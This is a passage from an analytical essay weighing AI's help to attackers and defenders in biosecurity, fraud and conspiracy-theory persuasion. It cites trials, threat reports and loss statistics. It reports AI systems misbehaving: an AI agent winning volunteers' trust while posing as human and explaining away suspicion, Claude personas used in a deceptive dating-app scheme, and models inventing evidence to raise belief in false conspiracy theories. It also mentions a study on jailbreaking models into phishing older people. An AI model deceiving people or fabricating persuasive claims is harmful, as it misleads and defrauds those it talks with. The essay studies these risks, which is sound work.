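Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 also describes a protective exercise. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

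This is good evidence that AI can spread scarce expertise among defenders. However, it has no comparison group, and the result was a plan rather than a resistant plant.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much of the total time a faster plan could save. Moderna's designers, for example, started from a published genome and moved about as fast as anyone ever had.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates | Days |
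|---|---|---|
| Published genome to finished design | January 11 to January 13, 2020 | 2 |
| First batch, early tests and permission to start a trial | to March 16 | 63 |
| Early human trials and preparation of the large one | to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application for authorization | to November 30 | 126 |
| Regulatory review | to December 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

Design took two days out of 342. If AI had done it instantly, the vaccine would have arrived on December 16.

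The two-day design time is a little misleading, because the designers relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. For a disease without such research, design could take much longer, and AI could save far more time. HIV, which still has no vaccine, is the extreme case. AI could also save time later by proposing candidates that are more likely to work, since a candidate that fails in a large trial wastes months.

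The large trial is harder to shorten. About 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the groups. The US regulator also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. Software can help choose trial sites where infections are rising and speed up the paperwork, but it cannot shorten the two months of observation.

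Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aim to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. That is less than a third of the time Moderna took. *Bioweapons*, a research report, presents the mission as a way to build on the speed with which scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna spent most of its time on human trials and review, which took 277 days. If the first two stages took 65 days again, 35 would remain for trials and review.

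No plausible improvement in design makes up that difference. The mission depends on moving work ahead of the outbreak: developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, collecting safety data on them, and keeping trial sites and factories ready. AI can help with the prototypes, but the rest needs money and staff during years without an outbreak, which governments have been bad at providing. A workshop report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) describes a boom-and-bust cycle of high-level White House interest in biosecurity leadership over nearly 30 years and six administrations.

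A vaccine must also reach people after it is authorized. A year after Moderna's vaccine was authorized, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. As with software patches, the share of people protected is roughly the product's effectiveness multiplied by the share of people who get it. Moderna's vaccine prevented about 94% of symptomatic cases in its trial. If 60% of a population takes such a vaccine, it directly protects about 56%, and a better design could raise that to at most 60%.

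### Defenses that need no drug

Some defenses, such as screening DNA orders, skip most of these stages. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop a harmful project before it produces anything physical, whether the plan came from an AI model, a textbook or an expert. Legitimate customers lose some time but usually get their order.

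Screening also needs updates as design tools improve. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed some AI-redesigned sequences, and that an update then caught most of them. This is closer to patching software than to developing a vaccine, but it has a large advantage over both because the update only has to reach a limited number of DNA suppliers, rather than every website owner or patient. Its value depends on how many suppliers screen properly, since a check at one company doesn't stop orders placed elsewhere.

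Detecting a threat early leaves more time for every other response. Laboratories usually test for known diseases, whereas metagenomic surveillance reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up an unfamiliar threat. According to *Bioweapons*, the Nucleic Acid Observatory pioneered this approach. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists better detection among AI's benefits for defenders, but says AI could also give attackers more sophisticated weapons.

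Suppose that cases double every five days. A warning that arrives 15 days sooner then comes when the outbreak is one eighth the size. Saving the two days that Moderna spent on design would make the outbreak about a quarter smaller when the vaccine arrived, assuming that cases were still doubling at that rate. A day saved has the same effect at any stage, but better surveillance can save more days than faster vaccine design.

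Physical measures can work even when nobody knows what the threat is. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines them as preparation for severe attacks. *Bioweapons* reports that one kind of ultraviolet light can inactivate more than 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. Cleaner indoor air also reduces ordinary infections, so a school or hospital gets some benefit even if no attack happens. But somebody has to pay for the equipment and install it in each building, and AI does little to speed that up.

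### Does biology favor offense?

People in biosecurity often say that attackers have the advantage in their field. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more cautiously that one study suggests offense is currently favored in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further.

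That study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three colleagues published at RAND in August 2025. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes its case as five asymmetries, four of which favor attackers:

- Speed: a pathogen spreads exponentially once somebody releases it, while vaccines and treatments go through slow stages.
- Cost: making something dangerous might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions.
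- Range of threats: more than 1,500 pathogens are known to infect humans. An attacker can choose one, as well as the time and place.
- Tolerance for failure: attackers can try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.
- Resources: defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret. This is the one that favors defenders.

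Turner notes that the study is not specifically about AI. His summary mentions AI mainly as one reason the defenders' advantage in resources could shrink. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about one of the five premises, not a measurement of how much AI has helped either side.

The speed premise is the strongest, and the vaccine timeline supports it. The others are weaker than they first appear. The cost comparison is between making one attempt and protecting everybody, but much of what defenders buy also works against natural disease. The range of threats matters for vaccines, which usually target one disease or a family of them, but it hardly matters for measures that clean the air. Each failed attempt also uses up the attacker's time and money, may injure the attacker, and gives the police another chance to notice.

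All four attacker advantages also concern somebody who already has a working weapon or can keep trying until one works. The main counterargument is that very few people ever reach that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself cites experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. The Active Site trial supports their view. Only nine of 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though they were paid by the hour, had no reason to hide and worked in a laboratory that supplied the equipment and materials.

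Attackers are also rare, which affects how much any uplift matters. Suppose, for illustration, that five people make a serious attempt in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, Active Site's estimate for a typical task, the total would rise to about 7%. At 2.62, the top of the interval, it would be about 12%. If AI also persuaded twice as many people to try, an effect that a trial of volunteers can't measure, those figures would roughly double.

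Lone novices who would attempt an attack are rare and lack skill, which offers real protection, but a small chance of a very large harm can still be the biggest part of the risk. Rarity and lack of skill offer much less protection against governments. According to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards, several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical programs. Such programs already have laboratories and trained staff, and trained people seem to get the most out of current models. Fear of retaliation, or of a disease spreading back across the border, is more likely to restrain these governments than a shortage of expertise.

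The claim that attackers have the advantage is therefore most convincing when a capable attacker faces a population that has to wait for a new vaccine, and much less so when a novice faces DNA screening and the practical difficulty of the work. Timing explains much of the difference. Both sides have slow physical stages that AI barely shortens, but an attacker can complete them before anyone knows of the threat, while a vaccine developer who starts after the outbreak has to complete them as people fall ill. Prototype vaccines, stockpiles, surveillance and air cleaning let defenders complete their slow stages before the outbreak too.

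## Scams run by AI and scams caught by AI

A fraudster has to get somebody to believe a story and then collect the money, which takes no laboratory and usually no software flaw. Language models can help fraudsters write the story. People who fight fraud can work on either step, by helping the victim see through the story or by stopping the payment.

### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim online, spends weeks or months winning their trust, and then steers them toward a fake investment platform. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations and then tested whether AI could do the trust-building.

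In the test, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told the volunteers that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The two followed similar plans, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than they trusted their human partners. The difference was statistically significant for the overall trust score, an average of several questionnaires (p = 0.007), and for emotional trust (p = 0.004), but not for reliability (p = 0.076). The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

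In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many of the four also installed the AI's app. An exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03 if all four did, and p = 0.07 if one didn't. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app itself.

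The trust result is firmer, but the AI was competing against university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work, rather than against real scammers. The AI was available all day and replied within minutes, and the volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. It may have won more trust mostly because it was available more. That would still be an advantage for a scam syndicate, though a smaller one over workers on long shifts.

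The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, which gave them a reason to trust both partners. We therefore can't infer from the install rates how many people would hand their savings to a stranger.

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 volunteers answered correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But the conversations must have contained usable clues, which most people ignored until the researchers asked. One volunteer had become suspicious during the week, but asked the AI partner about it and believed its explanation.

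The experiment stopped before the stage where scammers take the money. The insiders said syndicates give that stage to senior specialists. In one operation that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than a model. Syndicates can use forced labor instead of AI, which limits how much they would lose if they couldn't get a model.

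### Personal emails at the price of spam

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password by imitating messages from someone they trust. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people. A 2024 follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, repeated the comparison with newer models.

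| Who wrote the email | Clicked, 2023 study | Clicked, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| People using expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI and people together | 43–81% | 56% |

The two studies used different emails, so comparisons across the columns are rough. But compared with the experts in the same column, AI was well behind in 2023 and level with them in 2024.

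How much AI helps depends on the attacker. For somebody who could only send generic emails, the click rate rises from 12% to 54%. An expert's emails get no better, but the expert saves time. In a hypothetical case, an expert who spends half an hour on each email can write 200 in 100 hours and get 108 clicks. If AI cuts the time to two minutes per email, the same 100 hours produce 3,000 emails and 1,620 clicks.

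Generic spam was already almost free, so AI can hardly make it cheaper. But AI does lower the cost of tailoring messages to one person and of keeping up conversations for weeks, both of which used to take a lot of human labor.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and some clicked. The experiment included no human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written ones can work on older people but not whether they work better than human-written ones.

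In the 2023 study, four language models were also good at recognizing malicious intent in phishing emails. They sometimes did better than people but were often slightly less accurate. So some of the same skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, at least when the clues are in the text.

### What criminals have done with AI

Most of the scams that AI companies have caught are familiar ones done faster. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters in October 2025 that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. The scammers OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts.

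Efficiency gains can still do a lot of damage. OpenAI's next report, in February 2026, described a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much more automated operation. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person.

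The studio still needed real people to make the live video calls that convinced users the apps were authentic, and it mixed roughly one into the feed for every three AI personas. But it didn't need senior specialists to take the money, because users paid for the conversation by buying more messages. This made getting users to pay much easier than in a romance-baiting scam. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

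Anthropic found no new misuse technique in the case. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of those investigators sampled.

None of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which another lab copied a model's abilities. Fraudsters may have avoided those models because of their price or safeguards, but they evidently could manage without them. Withholding the most capable models therefore does much less to prevent fraud than it might to prevent hacking. Anthropic chose notable cases, and no company can describe the scammers it failed to catch, so these reports are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

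### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) gives the best-known figure for protective use. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams.

OpenAI did not explain how it counted, and it has described the ratio in different ways. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* reports three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer. A recap of an OpenAI event instead compares scam-detection interactions with attempts, and omits the words "up to". Counts of people and interactions can differ because one person may send several messages about the same suspicious text. The newsletter also reports around 15 million scam-check messages a month.

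OpenAI's count probably misses a larger share of the scammers than of the people checking for scams, which would make the true ratio lower than three. Scam checks are easy to recognize because the user asks whether something is a scam, but a scammer who wants a friendly message translated into Spanish looks like any other user. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onward, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies.

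Even an exact ratio of scam checks to scam requests would not measure whether AI prevents more harm than it causes. A scammer can send one AI-written message to thousands of people, while a check usually protects only the person who asks, who might have ignored the message anyway. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of preventing a $1,000 loss, and each scam request has a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. Three checks then save $150 on average, and one scam request costs victims $200. With other numbers, the checks would save far more than the scam request costs, and OpenAI has published nothing that would settle which numbers are right.

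Older Americans report large losses to online crime, but they are less likely than adults overall to use AI to check for scams. In a survey of 1,034 American adults that OpenAI cited in its newsletter, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 16% of the older adults. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That was more than a third of all reported losses.

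People also need some suspicion before they will check for a scam, and a skilled scammer spends weeks removing it. Victims usually decide alone to pay, and many never ask ChatGPT or anyone else for a second opinion.

### Blocking the payment

Software can check messages without waiting for the victim to ask. Gressel and colleagues used 250 AI-generated dialogues for each type of scam to test three filters that AI developers can use to screen conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of online-shopping scams, but it correctly identified none of the romance-baiting conversations, which were friendly on the surface. The other two filters, from OpenAI and Google, look mainly for abusive language and caught no scams.

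Llama Guard also flagged one of the 250 ordinary chats. Because scams are rare, even this low error rate would produce many false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 were a tax scam, a filter with these rates would catch about 98 scams in a million conversations and raise about 4,000 false alarms, or about 41 for each scam caught.

Banks can look at the payment instead of the conversation. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, divides losses by how the fraud works.

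| How the money left the account (UK) | Lost in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief paid without the account holder's permission | £703 million | −5% |
| The victim meant to pay somebody genuine, but the money went to a fraudster | £139 million | about −13% |
| The victim chose to pay the fraudster, for example for a fake investment | £437 million | +35% |
| Total | £1,280 million | +4% |

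Losses rose only where the victim wanted to make the payment. When a thief uses stolen card details, the bank can refuse the payment without persuading anybody. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of this unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take. That figure doesn't measure how many genuine payments banks blocked by mistake, and it may count the same thief more than once.

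When a victim believes they are paying their lawyer or employer, the bank can compare the name they enter with the name on the account and warn them if the two don't match. This check works whether or not the fraudster used AI to write the message or imitate a voice. Posing as a chief executive is one of the best-known examples of AI misuse. Fraudsters took £5.6 million from British accounts this way in 2025, less than half a percent of the total.

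Fake investments and romances are harder to stop, because the account belongs to the person the victim intends to pay. UK Finance says these victims tend to pay despite warnings, and that the scams often start with small payments that look normal. Some losses in the 2025 figures come from scams that began years earlier, since victims can take that long to realize what happened.

The trend continued in the first half of 2026. UK losses from payments that victims made themselves rose 22% from a year earlier, while losses from unauthorized payments fell 2% (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

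Fraud defense has a big advantage over software defense, because a bank that improves its detection system protects all its customers at once. Customers don't have to install anything, unlike website owners during the PHP emergency. British banks must also refund many victims, which gives them a financial reason to act that volunteer software maintainers lack. UK Finance (2026) puts refunds at £354.3 million, or 61% of what people lost in payments they made themselves.

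Some evidence suggests that the defenses are holding up. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases in which a victim made the payment rose only 7% across the industry. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. But they cover different sets of institutions, and better detection alone would raise BioCatch's count of attempts.

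A general-purpose model can also help stop fraud. At a bank taking part in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls. Anthropic described the case in one sentence, without explaining what the model detected or whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the transfer, so the case is an example of protective use rather than a measure of uplift. According to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), compromised business email cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, 2,000 times the amount of this transfer.

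Staff at British bank branches can sometimes stop a scam by calling the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. In 2025 they made 12,034 such calls and prevented £58.8 million in losses. The method works because it brings a second person into a decision the victim would otherwise make alone.

A bank can refuse a payment that buys cryptocurrency, but it can't stop what the customer does with the currency afterwards. About $11.4 billion of the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total, involved cryptocurrency, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

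### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025.

| Reported to the FBI, 2025 | Total | Related to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

Losses in the AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, account for 71% of the AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative.

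The headline of SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) suggests that the real toll is probably far higher than $893 million, and the FBI accepts that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The figures probably do undercount scams that involved AI, because victims often can't tell when it is used, as Gressel's volunteers couldn't during their week of chatting. But $893 million could still overstate marginal risk, the harm that AI added, because many of the same scams would have gone ahead with human writers.

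The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the AI figure appears to be the FBI's $893 million scaled up for underreporting rather than new evidence about AI.

Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. The FTC has estimated that the full cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Because the total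 is so uncertain, a moderate effect of AI would be very hard to see.

A comparison between the United States and Britain gives weak evidence that better AI models are not the main cause of rising fraud losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. British payment fraud losses rose 4% and were still slightly below their 2021 level, although scammers could use much the same AI models in both countries. If better models were the main cause, British losses should have risen much faster. The evidence is weak because the FBI adds up complaints about many kinds of online crime, while UK Finance counts payments that its members confirm as fraud.

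## Conversations that argue for and against conspiracy theories

Scammers and banks use AI for different jobs, so their gains are hard to compare. Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test because one model can argue for a theory with some people and against it with others, and researchers can measure how much each group's belief changes.

For a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. The study had 2,190 participants, according to TechRadar's *Can AI make you less gullible or is it a conspiracy?*. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), and the drop had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could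 do little to change such beliefs, because people hold them for other reasons. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello called the results a cause for optimism about people's willingness to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Later experiments tested how willingly people change their minds in response to bad arguments.

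### The same model, told to argue each side

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because committed believers and skeptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. Each person then talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

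A July revision, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), updated the figures and added a fourth experiment. It also corrected the January abstract, which had called all three experiments preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. They had filed no separate plan for the third experiment, which reused the second's registered design and changed only the instructions to the model.

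| Model and instructions | People | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (95% interval) | Fall in belief when it argued against (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2–15.1) | 12.1 (10.1–14.1) |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.3–13.4) | 12.9 (10.8–15.0) |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.6 (2.5–6.6) | 11.0 (8.7–13.3) |

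In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence for either side, and it raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. The first experiment's results are consistent with anything from debunking having the larger effect by one point to promotion having the larger effect by four points. In the second, the range runs from 3.6 points in favor of debunking to 1.7 points in favor of promotion.

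Standard GPT-4o behaved much like the version without safeguards because its safeguards rarely took effect. Both versions tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked them to.

The experiments had no group that talked about something else, so they can't separate the AI's effect from drift in beliefs that would have happened without it. Such drift would add to one measured effect and subtract from the other. If people would have become one point more skeptical without any argument, promotion's lead over debunking in the first experiment would grow from 1.5 points to 3.5. Earlier studies found very little drift, but the claim that the two effects are equal holds only to within a few points.

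Participants also thought better of the AI that misled them than of the debunking AI. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. This is probably because the debunking AI had to challenge something they half believed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. That difference is tiny, and in the second experiment it was not statistically significant. Participants gave these ratings before learning that the AI had misled them.

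Debunking did produce more very large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, while 7% moved that far toward belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale could explain part of the difference, because the average participant started at 55 and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

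### Why bad arguments worked

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why debunking works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation lowered committed believers' confidence by 10.9 points. When the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Announcing the AI's aim in advance, presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, though the experiment could easily have missed a loss smaller than about half the effect. A second experiment replicated the debunking result with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

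So people respond to evidence, which helps when the evidence is real. But they can't check a claim in the middle of a conversation, and an invented statistic looks much like a real one. In the two experiments that let GPT-4o invent evidence, debunking did not clearly beat promotion. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence because most of them are so implausible, but these results suggest that this isn't enough to protect people.

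A much larger study of political persuasion also suggests that AI persuades mainly through information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and whatever made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

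When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. The inaccuracy in this trade-off therefore seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what persuades people. If so, a persuader who insists on accuracy should lose little persuasiveness as long as there are enough true things to say, but someone promoting a false theory soon runs short of them.

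### Newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, repeated the comparison with four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Three of the models mostly did as the researchers asked.

| Model | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
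| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Average | 20.1 | 20.3 | 70% |

The three models' averages are about eight points higher than standard GPT-4o's for promotion and seven points higher for debunking. These gains are very close to what the symmetry assumption predicts, and much closer than any result in the cybersecurity tests. Better models may not explain the whole increase, since these models also wrote about twice as much per conversation and the participants came from a different sample. The balance also holds only on average, because Claude Opus 4.6 was better at promoting theories and Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking them. Claude moved people furthest toward the theory while making the fewest false claims of the three, which fits Hackenburg's finding that fabrication adds little to persuasion.

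Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 usually did not promote a theory when asked. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. If GPT-5.2 is included, asking a newer model to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief by an average of 11.6 points, slightly less than asking GPT-4o did. Whether harmful persuasion has kept pace with helpful persuasion therefore depends on which models are available to people who want to promote conspiracy theories.

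### Correcting the false beliefs

To correct the new beliefs, the researchers gave each misled participant a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. One participant was initially unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the rebuttal.

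Most people's beliefs moved less than that, but in the same pattern, so the new beliefs were evidently not resistant to correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start.

But this correction took place under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes, after participants had read a warning that the AI may have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. The correcting model also had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, so it could rebut the specific claims the first model had made. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get none of this help, and might never find out that they had been misled.

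Some of the misleading conversation's effect may also have remained after the correction. People who heard the case against the theory from the start ended 12.1 points lower in the first experiment, about six points below those who were misled and then corrected. In the second experiment the gap was nearly ten points. Some gap is expected, because the correction only rebutted particular false claims and was not designed to make the best case against the theory.

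Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because leaving people misled to find out would be unethical. The two-month result from 2024 applies only to debunking. The closest evidence on how long persuasion in any direction lasts comes from Hackenburg's political conversations, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### Telling the model to be accurate

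In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Conversations promoting a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Debunking conversations lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model could evidently distinguish many of its false claims from true ones.

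The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers also withdrew permission to invent evidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy instruction. And they recruited the participants separately from those in the second experiment, who were about 11 years older on average. The debunking effect stayed steady, though, so the new participants probably weren't just harder to persuade.

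The instruction reduced promotion in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of what it had been. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the first group of conversations, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments in the second account for somewhat more than half of it.

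The 4.6 points that remained are still a problem, because a model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. A fact-checker going through them claim by claim would find relatively little to flag. Since these more accurate conversations were almost as persuasive as the average, it is also less clear why the instruction worked so well. Perhaps a model that is told to be truthful also mentions the evidence on the other side, which would weaken its case even if all its claims had already been true without the instruction.

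Somebody also has to give the model the accuracy rule. That would usually be the company or person who runs the chatbot, because they write the standing instructions it follows in every conversation. A health agency could add the rule and lose almost none of its persuasiveness, but a propagandist would leave it out. In June, Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) reported on a chatbot that was spreading conspiracy theories about Europe. The people who run such a service are unlikely to add the rule voluntarily.

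The developer can instead train the model to resist arguing for conspiracy theories, which restricts everyone who uses it. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible in a strong model, although the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI did it. But the same experiment included three other models that would serve a promoter well. A small model may also be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to persuade, and it became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers can't add an accuracy rule to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

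### From private belief to public posts

The fourth experiment also had participants write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rate how likely they would be to share it. Debunking clearly had more effect than promotion. It cut the share of people who would publicly post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in favor by less than nine points, which was not quite statistically significant, and promotion by Gemini made no clear difference.

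Costello and colleagues estimate that when models followed their instructions, debunking affected posts about three times as much as promotion did. Their ratio for all conversations is 28, mostly because GPT-5.2 argued for the opposite side from the one it was assigned. They suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

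If real posts follow the same pattern, a promoter would find it hard to get the people they persuaded to spread the theory. However, nobody in the experiment posted anything, and all the participants had started out unsure. People who already believe a theory firmly may be much less cautious. A promoter can also have an AI write and publish posts without persuading anyone to do it.

### Who would have these conversations

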